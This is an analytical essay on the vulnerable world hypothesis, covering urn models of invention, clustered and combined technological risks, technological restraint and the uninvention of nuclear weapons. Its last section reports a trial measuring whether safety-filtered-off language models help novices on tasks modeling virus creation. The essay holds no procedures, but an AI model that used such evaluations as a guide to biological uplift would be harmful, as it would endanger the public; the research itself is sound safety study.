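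The urn starts with N₀ balls, all of different colors. At every draw, somebody takes out a ball at random, records it, and puts it back with ρ extra copies, which is the same reinforcement as in Pólya's urn. If nobody has drawn that color before, they also add ν + 1 balls of new colors, which represent the possibilities that the novelty has opened up.

Let D be the number of different colors that have come up after t draws. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is the number of balls with colors nobody has drawn, divided by the number of all the balls in the urn:

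chance of a novelty = (N₀ + νD) / (N₀ + (ν + 1)D + ρt)

The top line has ν rather than ν + 1 because each novelty adds ν + 1 undrawn colors and uses up one. In the long run, the growth of D depends on whether reinforcement or triggering is stronger.

| Balance | Number of novelties after t draws | Chance that a draw is new |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement stronger (ν < ρ) | grows as t^(ν/ρ) | keeps falling |
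| Equal (ν = ρ) | grows as t / log t | falls very slowly |
| Triggering stronger (ν > ρ) | grows in proportion to t | levels off above zero |

With ρ = 8 and ν = 5, for example, the exponent is 0.625, so ten times as many draws produce only about 4.2 times as many novelties. This result depends on triggering. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (2017) compares the model with Hoppe's urn, an older model in which new colors appear but do not lead to others, and the number of colors grows only as the logarithm of the number of draws.

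Tria and colleagues compared the model with records of human activity. In each record, the number of different items grew roughly as a power of the record's length, with exponents of 0.45 for words in a collection of texts, 0.56 for artists and 0.68 for songs played on the music service Last.fm, 0.77 for pages edited on Wikipedia, and 0.78 for tags users attached to web pages on del.icio.us. Related items also came in bursts, which largely disappeared when Tria and colleagues shuffled the records at random. To reproduce the bursts, they had to add a rule that makes balls related to the last one drawn more likely to come up next.

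None of these records is about technology, and the researchers acknowledge that applying the model to inventions is speculative. Playing a song for the first time is also very different from composing one, and many of the recorded "novelties" were new only to one user. The model is better evidence that an urn can represent dependence than that invention follows this growth law. In the model, each new ball also comes from a single earlier ball, whereas many inventions combine several earlier ones.

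Even so, the triggering urn is useful for examining Bostrom's claim that continued research would eventually bring out any black ball. The claim is true in this model, but the wait can be very long. The urn grows by at least ρ balls with every draw, so the chance of picking one particular ball on draw t is about 1 in ρt. With ρ = 8 and ν = 5, a ball in the urn that is still undrawn at the thousandth draw has about an even chance of remaining undrawn after 256,000 draws. But if a fixed share of the new colors is black, the chance that a civilization survives continued drawing still approaches zero, because the number of new colors drawn grows without limit.

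### Dangerous technologies in clusters

Shared prerequisites also make dangerous technologies arrive in groups. Suppose there are 100 possible black balls, each with a 5 per cent chance of coming within reach this century. If these chances are independent, the probability that none comes within reach is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent. Now suppose the 100 form ten groups of ten, and each group depends on one gateway technology with a 5 per cent chance of being invented. The average number within reach is still five, but the probability of none is now 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent.

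In the other 40 per cent of cases, at least ten black balls come within reach at once, and safeguards that could have coped with one may fail. Clustering therefore makes a civilization more likely to avoid black balls altogether, but leaves it worse off if it doesn't. Clustering also means that refusing a single invention could keep a whole group out of reach. Bostrom has something like this in mind when he advises people to think twice before speeding up enabling technologies such as DNA synthesis machines.

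But gateways rarely lead only to black balls, and they may also lead to protective technologies. The Geissler tube, a gas-filled glass curiosity of the 1850s, led to neon and fluorescent lighting, X-rays and the diode that began the electronics industry. A government that had blocked the Geissler tube to prevent one of its descendants would also have prevented, or at least delayed, the rest.

Lock-in can prevent a civilization from drawing a black ball for as long as the lock-in lasts. If a dangerous weapon could only have been developed from an engine that lost out to a competitor early on, nobody may ever invent it. But lock-in can also lead a civilization to miss the safe technology and develop the dangerous one. Early adopters respond to price and convenience, so there is no general reason to expect the path they choose to be the safer one.

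### Searching dangerous terrain

In *The Fragile World Hypothesis*, the risk researcher David Manheim replaces the urn with a different problem from probability theory. A gambler has a limited number of coins to play on slot machines with unknown odds. Each coin can go into the best machine found so far (exploiting) or a less familiar one (exploring). A gambler who explores too little may miss a much better machine, but exploring too much wastes coins. Manheim then replaces the gambler with a robot that searches a landscape for rewards, which stand for new technologies. Unlike the gambler, the robot can fall into a trap and be destroyed.

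In this picture, technologies have positions, so a discovery opens up the technologies near it rather than a random sample of all possible ones. The robot also chooses its direction. Bostrom's differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, makes no sense in the literal urn, but here it amounts to fencing off the parts of the landscape most likely to contain traps.

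The robot can also stop exploring, and a small calculation shows when it should. Suppose that each year of exploration permanently adds 1 per cent of the starting level to a civilization's annual benefits and carries a fixed risk of ruin. Suppose too that the future is so long that the benefits received during the search hardly matter. With r as the yearly risk and k as the number of years spent exploring, the civilization does best on average by choosing k to maximize

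(1 − r)^k × (1 + 0.01k)

If r is 0.1 per cent, the best plan is to explore for about 900 years and then stop. If r is 0.5 per cent, it is best to stop after about 100 years, and if r is 1 per cent, it is best not to explore at all. Jones's model of deadly growth has a similar stopping point. The 900-year plan carries a 59 per cent chance of ruin, so anyone who gives more weight to avoiding ruin than a simple average does would stop much sooner.

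The search model requires information that nobody has. Unlike a gambler, who can learn the odds by losing coins, a civilization cannot learn the odds of a fatal trap by falling into it. In an earlier draft of *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World*, Manheim (2018) conceded that no one can specify the best strategy without understanding how the black balls are distributed. His landscape describes how inventions depend on one another better than the urn does, but it does not make the probability of disaster easier to estimate.

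### How harmless inventions could add up to collapse

Manheim also proposes that a civilization could be ruined without ever meeting a trap. In Bostrom's terms, white and gray balls might accumulate until together they cause a collapse. In the robot analogy, the robot's own digging makes the ground unstable. Manheim calls this the fragile world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock large enough for complete collapse is close to certain. He offers it as a fifth type of vulnerability, in addition to Bostrom's four.

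He starts from a basic model of a system that works only if all its components work. If component i fails with probability F_i, and failures are independent, then

chance of system failure = 1 − ∏(1 − F_i)

where ∏ means that the terms (1 − F_i) for all the components are multiplied together. With 100 necessary components, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing, the system fails 1 − 0.99^100 of the time, or about 63 per cent. With ten such components it would fail less than 10 per cent of the time. This is the survival formula for the urn again, with components in place of draws, and no single component has to be dangerous.

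The result is very sensitive to backups. If each of the 100 components has a spare that fails independently, both fail once in 10,000 times, and the chance of system failure drops from 63 per cent to about 1 per cent. Manheim's case therefore depends on the claim that real systems lack independent spares. He observes that a traditional farm needed a family, a blacksmith and draft animals, and could often borrow from its neighbors when something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on the same satellite positioning, specialized chips and remote servers as its neighbors.

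Shared components also determine whether a failure stays local. Suppose a civilization has ten critical systems, each with a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, all ten have a 1 in 100 billion billion chance of failing in the same year. If all ten rely on one supplier and fail only when it does, the chance is 1 in 100. Manheim accepts that complete collapse would be vanishingly unlikely without such correlation.

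He has some evidence that it occurs. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down. Later research on firms in consumer goods, health care and manufacturing found that 12 to 13 per cent of their direct suppliers depended on the same suppliers further up the chain. Depending on one method can be as bad as depending on one factory. The Spectre security flaw affected processors across the industry because they all used the same technique for guessing which instructions would come next.

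Firms have reasons to make their own systems more reliable, but Manheim argues they will do too little. A company can lose no more than it is worth, even if its failure does far more damage to others. He also thinks moderate precautions could make things worse. If small failures become rare, people have fewer chances to notice weaknesses, and they build larger and more closely connected systems before the next failure. By then they may have scrapped the old equipment and lost the skills to use it, leaving them no simpler system to return to.

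Manheim names three assumptions and accepts that the hypothesis would be refuted if any of them turned out to be false:

1. In at least one critical system, such as agriculture, communication or transport, new technologies continue to increase efficiency at the expense of resilience.
2. Economic growth does not create such abundance that people can easily afford robustness.
3. Fragility remains hard to identify, so that at least some failures come as a surprise.

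The first assumption is the easiest to satisfy, since one critical system is enough. But systems don't always become fragile as they grow more complex, and computer networks have not. Manheim attributes this to deliberate design, though he adds that such designs protect only against the faults that engineers expect. The third assumption could fail if simulation or formal methods of checking software became good enough to find weak points with few resources.

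Even if all three hold, fragile systems might not bring down a civilization. Manheim also requires that people cannot replace the complex systems with simpler ones, that failures are rare enough for complexity to outgrow what people can maintain, and that failures either spread or have a common cause. His cases make each of these conditions plausible, but none of the cases involved devastation close to that in Bostrom's definition. They show that hidden dependence exists, but they don't show that it is increasing too fast for repairs to keep up.

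The word "indefinitely" also makes the hypothesis easier to satisfy than it looks. Any constant yearly chance of collapse, however small, adds up to near certainty over unlimited time. The 2018 draft has a more informative version, in which ever smaller shocks become likely to cause complete collapse. Researchers could in principle measure that change in how systems respond to shocks.

A dangerous combination can involve as few as two technologies. Suppose that no technology is harmful alone, but each pair has a one-in-a-million chance of being disastrous. A thousand technologies form 499,500 pairs, which gives a 39 per cent chance of at least one disastrous pair. Two thousand technologies form almost 2 million pairs, and the chance rises to 86 per cent. If the danger came from individual technologies instead, with the same 39 per cent risk for the first thousand, doubling the number would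 raise the risk only to 63 per cent. Real technologies do not all interact, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why inspecting each technology separately could miss most of the risk.

Bostrom's precise statement of the vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) allows for this, because it refers to "a set of capabilities" rather than a single invention. Manheim relies on that wording when he argues that the VWH could be true even if the urn held no black balls. But his version calls for different remedies. Preventive policing and changing people's motives would do little against a collapse that nobody intended. Global governance and restrictions on technological development might help, but Manheim mainly recommends investing in technologies that make systems more resilient.

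## Whether societies can choose what gets invented

People steer technology on purpose, although accidents also play a part, as they did in deciding the width of the world's railways. Governments fund some research and forbid other research, companies look for products that will sell, and scientists sometimes refuse work they think is wrong. The urn model leaves out these choices. Bostrom amends it by adding a crowd of prospectors who reach in "in hopes of gold and glory, and citations", but neither version shows who pays the prospectors or who could stop them. Critics can therefore object that the urn obscures who is drawing and makes invention look like something that just happens to a society.

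If funders, laws and customs decide where people search, a society might leave a black ball in the urn by never looking for it. This depends on how much of the course of technology people can choose.

### Strong and weak determinism

Technological determinism holds that technology develops by its own logic and that it shapes society more than society shapes it. Only the first claim bears directly on the urn model. Its strong form is that the same inventions arrive in the same order whatever anybody chooses. The Cosmos Institute, which disputes this view, quotes developers of AI agents who expect humanity to build "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" regardless of present decisions. The weak form is that existing knowledge and competition push technology in certain directions, but societies can still influence when an invention arrives, what form it takes and sometimes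 whether it arrives at all.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) gave the best-known defense of the view that technologies are invented in a fixed sequence. He argued that the steam mill follows the hand mill because it is the next stage in the mastery of nature. Multiple discovery suggested to him that people advance along a frontier of knowledge rather than discovering things "in grab-bag fashion". He also pointed out that technology makes few sudden leaps. Nobody in 1700, for example, tried to extract power from the atom. He added that many scientists would be willing to predict technology's general capabilities 25 or even 50 years ahead.

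Heilbroner attributed the order in which inventions appear to what a society knows and what it can make. Hero of Alexandria built a steam-driven toy in antiquity, but a useful steam engine needed large iron cylinders cast with reasonable accuracy. Even James Watt and Matthew Boulton had trouble fitting the piston to the cylinder.

This is good evidence that inventions have prerequisites, but not that they are inevitable. Heilbroner applied his sequence only to societies that wanted to develop productive technology, and he thought that rewards and government policy partly determined the direction technology took. The manufacture of interchangeable parts, for example, began in France and then independently in England, but did not become established in either country. It succeeded in America, where the government supported it and labor was expensive.

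Preventing an invention may also be difficult because the same capability can be reached in several ways. Heilbroner quotes a list by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who counted 21 basically different means of flying, 20 or 30 ways to control birth and four ways to make uranium explosive. If four routes lead to a dangerous capability, and a government has an even chance of closing each one independently, it has only about a 6 per cent chance of closing all four. Clancy similarly notes that although the number of possible technologies is vast, only a small part of them may be useful, and many paths may lead there. Inevitability is therefore more plausible for a broad capability, such as flight, than for any particular machine.

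The political scientist Bruce Bimber distinguished three ideas that people call technological determinism. The first is that a society has come to value efficiency so highly that it lets technical standards override other concerns. The second is that technologies have unintended consequences. The third is that natural laws and past inventions leave only one possible course. Only the third would make restraint impossible, because a society can change its values, and unintended consequences do not show that an invention was unavoidable.

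### How social choices shape a technology

Sociologists who study the social shaping of technology emphasize choices that determinists tend to overlook. In 1984 Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the bicycle to show how different groups can want different things from one machine. Athletic young men in the late nineteenth century liked the speed and danger of the high-wheeled bicycle. Many women and older riders found it unsafe or impractical, and designers responded with lower bicycles. The air-filled tire began as a way to reduce vibration. Racing cyclists had no interest in that, but they accepted the tire once it proved faster. On this account, the modern bicycle succeeded because it satisfied several groups, and its design looks more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time.

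MacKenzie, a sociologist who edited *The Social Shaping of Technology* (1985) with Judy Wajcman, saw a connection between such research and the "alternative technology" movement, whose members tried to build machines suited to a different kind of society. *Counterfactual History and the History of Technology*, published in Technology's Stories, draws on the historian David Noble to argue that treating technology as autonomous hides the interests behind it and the question of who benefits and who is harmed. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to see a technology as unavoidable, and treats that belief as an obstacle to democratic choice.

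These arguments weaken the case for the urn as a description of how invention works, but they are less useful for estimating the danger. Riders and manufacturers influenced the bicycle's design, but nobody was trying to prevent bicycles altogether. Choosing between designs of a dangerous technology helps only if some designs lack the destructive capability and nobody who wants that capability can develop the designs that have it.

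### How competition can override preferences

In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed a mechanism, "military-economic adaptationism", that could make technology look autonomous even though people make every decision. If a technology makes the groups that use it richer or stronger in war, those groups grow, conquer their neighbors or attract imitators. Groups that refuse it fall behind until they adopt it or become insignificant. The technology can become universal in this way even if everybody would have preferred a world without it.

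Growth alone can produce this result, but slowly. Suppose countries with 10 per cent of the world economy adopt a technology and grow by 3 per cent a year, while the rest refuse it and grow by 2 per cent. If no country switches, the adopters will have about 23 per cent of the world economy after a century and 67 per cent after three centuries. If the technology adds only a tenth of a percentage point to growth, their share after three centuries is 13 per cent. War and imitation can work much faster, but a society may be able to go without a small advantage for a very long time.

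Dafoe thought that determinists and their critics could both be right at different scales. A historian who follows one workshop for a decade will see many choices, while one who compares whole civilizations over centuries will see the effects of competition. The mechanism also works only under certain conditions:

- The advantage must go to the adopter. A benefit that everybody shares gives nobody a lead.
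- The advantage must be large enough to affect survival or power, and there must be no cheaper substitute.
- Rivals must be close enough to exploit a refusal, and no agreement can reliably restrain them.

The AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), lists the 250-year ban on firearms in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns as a case of government policy holding a technology back. The ban was never complete, but the shoguns could maintain tight controls because they had pacified the country and kept most foreigners out. After American warships forced an end to that isolation in the 1850s, Japan rapidly acquired modern weapons.

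A feared rival can have the same effect as a real one. Bostrom recalls that many scientists on the Manhattan Project justified their work by the danger that Nazi Germany would get the bomb first, although they continued after Germany's defeat. He also imagines that careful calculations had shown a 1 per cent chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. The project's leaders would have wanted everybody to wait, but they might still have tested the bomb because they could not trust Germany to wait.

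### Cases in which people held back

Maas argues that observers underestimate restraint because technologies that nobody built leave few traces. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though he acknowledges that many need further investigation. The cases include Edward Teller's plan for a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, and the radiological "death dust" that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up. Most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that states undertook or considered also ended without a lasting arsenal.

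His collection shows that restraint happens but not how often, and the early lists of multiple discoveries had the same limitation. In some of his cases, nobody decided to refrain. Weavers worked for five thousand years without the flying shuttle, which was introduced in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. English investors neglected mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to the idea that gasoline cars were more masculine, but the poor range of the electric cars' batteries may be enough to explain it.

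States that abandoned nuclear weapons programs chose not to acquire a technology that others had already invented. In the urn model, that ball had already been drawn. Far fewer cases involve a decision to leave a ball in the urn, as when biologists called in 2024 for nobody to create "mirror" bacteria.

AI Impacts, an organization that studies the future of artificial intelligence, uses a stricter test. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* covers cases in which an actor could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The three cases it has investigated are solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight), nuclear power, and "challenge trials" (deliberately infecting volunteers to test a vaccine). The cost estimates for these cases in the table below come from AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

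| Case | Who held back | For how long | Estimated cost | A rival's reason to defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments | Molecular biologists | About seven months, 1974–75 | Delayed research | Credit for discoveries |
| Solar geoengineering | Scientists, governments and international bodies | Since 1974, with much more research after 2006 | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Weak, because others would share the benefits |
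| Nuclear power | Some countries, including Italy and Germany | Decades, varying by country | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Moderate, because other energy sources exist |
| Vaccine challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | Since 1974, with exceptions | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives in the COVID-19 pandemic | Weak without regulators' approval |
| Biological weapons | The Soviet Union promised to, but did not | Not at all | None, since it continued | Strong, because it could hope to keep a secret arsenal |

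The DNA pause began in July 1974, when the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists to postpone certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms. In February 1975, biologists met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. The pause worked among a few specialists who knew one another and relied on the same funders and journals. It was also short, and researchers could expect to resume. Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can delay a line of research while they work out safeguards, but much weaker evidence that they could abandon one forever.

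Solar geoengineering comes closer to a refusal to look inside the urn, because its opponents have blocked experiments as well as deployment. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, estimates that it would cost $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of its possible benefit. Opponents object that nobody has shown it to be safe, but the evidence is missing partly because of their opposition. The restraint partly depended on a taboo among climate scientists. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an influential member of the field, published a paper on using airborne particles to reduce warming. Two years later, the number of papers on the subject had grown more than twentyfold.

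Nuclear power shows how limits on use can slow invention. Builders normally learn to make a technology more cheaply as they make more of it. If each doubling of output cuts the cost by 20 per cent, the cost falls to about 11 per cent of the original after ten doublings, but only to 51 per cent after three. Nuclear construction costs fell in roughly this way until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then reduced the number of plants and made small experiments with new designs harder, and costs began to rise. Korzekwa blames American safety oversight for a tenfold increase, though he is a declared critic of that oversight and other causes may have contributed.

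The estimates for all three cases are rough. For nuclear power, Korzekwa gives costs of tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, which is more than the range in the table. For challenge trials, he writes of "many thousands" of lives, while the table has at least 100,000. He admits he did not research most of his comparison figures carefully.

He also raises a more basic doubt, that the people who refrained might not have gained much by going ahead. A vaccine that arrives a month sooner may save thousands of lives without earning its manufacturer much more money. A country that cools the planet pays the full cost but shares the result with everyone. Dafoe's mechanism should be weak under these conditions, so such cases cannot show that a society would resist a technology that promised a decisive advantage over its rivals.

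The Soviet biological weapons program is a better test of that situation. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which banned the development and possession of such weapons and came into force in 1975. It then secretly expanded its program, which employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the program only in 1992. The treaty had no provision for inspections, and Soviet leaders suspected that the United States was cheating too. Korzekwa, who thinks social norms can strongly constrain technology, says the program is the best example he can think of in which a government secretly broke such a norm. The United States had unilaterally given up offensive biological weapons in 1969. It could do so without losing much military strength because it still had nuclear weapons.

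Societies also do not necessarily restrain the most dangerous technologies. Korzekwa observes that regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something useful, so they have a reason to refuse even very valuable proposals. After the Chernobyl disaster, many people concluded that nuclear power should be abolished, though the accident was equally an argument for safer reactors. A society that can refuse inventions can still reject a beneficial one (a white ball) while pursuing a catastrophic one (a black ball).

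Advanced artificial intelligence is an unsettled case. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, argued that people who fear a catastrophic machine should at least consider preventing its construction, not only try to build a safer one first. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to the evaluators and that its rival OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI also said that month that it would pause training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Associated Press. None of these commitments binds a competitor, however, and ETV Bharat reported that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. Korzekwa expects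 companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make restraint harder. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* supports serious efforts at restraint but opposes abandoning technical safety research in their favor.

### Bostrom's case for changing the order

Bostrom accepts that societies can influence invention. He considers it sensible to avoid particular lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium. That research could make bomb material easier to produce, and slightly cheaper nuclear energy would hardly make up for the risk. But he rejects general relinquishment, which would mean stopping technological development altogether. Because he counts ideas and institutions as technologies, this would require almost all inventive activity to stop. He thinks that such a halt is unrealistic and that permanent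 stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe.

This reply only partly answers the objection about hidden choices. If a government can steer research away from laser enrichment, inventions are not literally blind draws from an urn. But keeping a black ball in the urn for good would require every capable country to refrain, including those with strong reasons to defect. A system that could reliably ensure this would be a form of the global governance that the semi-anarchic default condition lacks, so it would take a civilization out of that condition. The vulnerable world hypothesis (VWH) already makes an exception for civilizations that leave it.

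Temporary restraint requires less control over invention than permanent restraint. Differential technological development, which means developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, can work even if strong determinists are right that everything possible will eventually be invented, as long as people can change when things are invented.

Suppose a weapon will become usable in 20 years and an adequate defense in 30, with a 3 per cent chance of devastation in each year between. The total risk is about 26 per cent. If researchers delay the weapon by five years and bring the defense forward by three, both technologies still arrive, but the gap shrinks to two years and the risk to about 6 per cent. If governments instead halve the speed of all research, the weapon arrives in year 40 and the defense in year 60, so the gap doubles to 20 years and the risk rises to about 46 per cent. Slowing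 all research equally can therefore increase the risk, unless the extra time also makes the world better at handling the weapon.

Bostrom thinks delaying a dangerous technology might help even without a specific defense against it, if civilization is gradually becoming better at dealing with black balls. He would therefore speed up technologies that are mainly protective, such as better monitoring of disease outbreaks and easier detection of secret weapons programs. But he concedes that differential development cannot solve a lasting vulnerability, such as one where destruction remains easier than defense however far technology advances. It also requires people to know in advance which technologies are dangerous, so Bostrom gives the balls textures that offer a clue to their color.

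### When one actor is enough

Even people who share the same aims and face no competition may fail to withhold a dangerous discovery. Suppose 20 laboratories could each publish one, publication would do more harm than good, and all of them want to do the right thing. Each laboratory decides independently and has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly choosing to publish. The chance that all 20 refrain is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent. With five laboratories it would be about 23 per cent, and with a hundred, more than 99 per cent.

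Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can act for everyone, the outcome depends on whoever has the most favorable opinion of the action, and that person is likely to have overestimated its value. Dafoe's actors adopt a technology because they fear falling behind, but the unilateralist's curse only requires people to disagree about an action's value. For example, in Bostrom's "easy nukes" story, an opponent of the ban on nuclear physics publishes the secret to show that the ban is ineffective.

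The figure of 64 per cent assumes that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. If they do, each would have to reduce its own chance of error to about 0.26 per cent to bring the group's risk down to 5 per cent. If they all rely on the same evidence, they will tend to be right or wrong together, and in the extreme case the chance of publication falls to 5 per cent.

The laboratories could also agree to publish only if a majority favored it. A harmful discovery would then be published only if at least 11 of the 20 made the same mistake, which has a chance of less than one in a billion if their errors are independent. Giving every laboratory a veto would make publishing a harmful discovery even less likely, but it could also block a useful one. If each laboratory had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, there would be a 64 per cent chance that at least one did. A majority rule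 makes both errors unlikely among people who are willing to follow it, but it does not stop a laboratory that never joined the agreement or a member of the apocalyptic residual who wants the harm.

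## Whether an invention can be undone

Under a literal reading of the urn, nobody can undo a dangerous discovery once it has been published. Bostrom says without qualification that we cannot "un-invent", but later in the same paper he describes vulnerabilities as opening and closing. He says that one can close through "technological regress", when people lose the ability to produce the dangerous effect, though he expects little from this in the case of easy nukes.

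Whether he is right depends on what people lose. They may lose the idea, so that nobody knows the invention is possible. They may keep the idea but lose the skill to carry it out, or keep both but lose the industry that supplies the materials, equipment and workers. A country that closes its last shipyard still has books on shipbuilding and, for a few decades, retired shipwrights. Ideas are the hardest of these to lose because copies remain after their authors die, while a skill can disappear with the last people who have it.

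Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, applies a similar distinction to nuclear arsenals, which he treats as products of a system of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions. He argues that a state makes disarmament harder to reverse by dismantling that whole system, not just the weapons.

### The case for "uninvention"

Tacit knowledge is practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully capture in written instructions. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, couldn't explain how they do it. Such skills are hard to recover once lost. Some archaeologists believe they have relearned how to make Stone Age flint tools, but they can't be sure they work the flint as the original toolmakers did.

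MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that nuclear weapons depend on tacit skill. If states stopped designing the weapons and no new designers learned from experienced ones, the weapons would "in an important (though qualified) sense" have been uninvented. The physics textbooks would survive, but after perhaps two generations, a state that wanted the weapons again would have to repeat much of the original work rather than simply copy the old designs. This is why MacKenzie and Spinardi speak of "uninvention" and "reinvention".

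MacKenzie and Spinardi had three kinds of evidence. The first came from the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which designed the original bombs. In their newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they recount that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated.

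The second was a series of interviews with nearly fifty current or retired members of weapons laboratories, mostly Los Alamos and its American rival, Livermore. In a chapter of *Knowing Machines* written with Spinardi, MacKenzie (1996) reports that the designers said even their best computer programs only approximated reality, and that new designers acquired judgment by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests. Older staff recalled that people had come to trust the programs too much during a three-year pause in testing that began in 1958. A test after the pause revealed a serious error.

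Many of these designers opposed a ban on testing, so they had a motive to stress the value of experience. But the minority who favored a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered, and neither did the computing specialists, who might have been expected to defend the programs.

The third kind of evidence was the time that later programs took.

| Country | Program began | First test | Years taken | Contact with members of an earlier successful team | Began by copying |
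|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | No | No |

Written information did not let the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb faster than the Americans had. Its team had a detailed description from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for the Soviets, and Stalin gave the work the highest priority, but it still took four years. An official asked the team's leader, Yuli Khariton, why he wanted as many as 70 people for his design center, and he ended up needing many times that number. Britain also underestimated the staff it would need, although several of its scientists had worked at Los Alamos. A 1944 plan assumed that fewer than 400 people could handle both reactors and weapons, but by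 the start of 1952 more than 1,000 were working on weapons alone.

These durations are weaker evidence than they appear, because each country also had to produce its own nuclear material, normally a much larger job than designing the weapon, and some had less money or urgency than others. MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore decline to estimate how long the design work alone would take. They also acknowledge that the first tests abroad all seem to have succeeded, which counts against the view that the skill is very hard to acquire without a teacher. Livermore, by contrast, could consult the records at Los Alamos and still had three disappointing tests before its first success in 1955, though this was partly because it had chosen not to copy Los Alamos.

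### A material the United States forgot how to make

The United States later lost a skill of this kind unintentionally. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains American warheads, needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies and is quoted by Fox News, the NNSA had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the staff who knew how had retired or left.

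The GAO also reported in *Nuclear Weapons* that the NNSA had a plan for managing this risk but failed to carry it out effectively, and so missed its target of producing the first refurbished warhead in September 2007. The problem caused $69 million in cost overruns and a delay of at least a year. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites these figures as evidence of bad management and rejects the view that the agency lacked technical expertise.

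The two explanations are compatible, since a better-run agency would have kept fuller records or started sooner. Fogbank shows that an organization can lose a skill within about twenty years even if it still has the finished product. But the NNSA had old records, working laboratories and a large budget, and the reported delay was much shorter than the time any country took to build its first bomb. A state that had disarmed completely and dismissed its designers would have far fewer of these resources.

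### How a state could recover the skill

Written records shorten the recovery even if they cannot replace experience. Bostrom reports that without its spies, the Soviet atomic bomb program would have succeeded within another year or two. By that estimate, espionage saved one or two years out of five or six. Fuchs's information and a published American history of the project also gave the Soviet team enough confidence to try fewer approaches at once than the Americans had.

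People are also very unlikely to forget that nuclear weapons are possible. Before Britain's test in 1952, many in France thought that only a superpower could build a bomb. The test undermined that belief, and the French government committed to a weapons program two years later. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that knowing a bomb is possible makes reinvention more likely. They also accept that engineers could learn some of the relevant skills in the civilian nuclear industry, and they say they cannot rule out a shorter route to a crude weapon.

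France and China built nuclear weapons without personal help from designers who had already built one. The need for tacit knowledge evidently does not stop a determined state, but it can slow one down. Iraq's program seems to have begun in the mid-1970s and still had no weapon in 1991, despite buying a lot of advanced equipment. A shortage of skilled people was one of its main weaknesses, though Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 also set it back.

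MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, and hope it would give other countries time to notice an attempt at reinvention. Suppose inspectors have a 30 per cent chance each year of discovering a secret program. A program that needs five years has a 17 per cent chance of finishing unnoticed. If surviving records and skills reduce the time to two years, the chance rises to 49 per cent. The loss of skills is therefore useful even if a state could eventually recover them, but only if somebody is watching and can respond.

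### Whether AI can replace experience

A language model might weaken the barrier of tacit knowledge by answering a beginner's questions as an experienced colleague would. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial that tested this with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without guidance on five tasks that together modeled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Of these participants, 76 could use the internet but not language models. The other 77 could also use language models, including the leading ones from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

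The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference this small.

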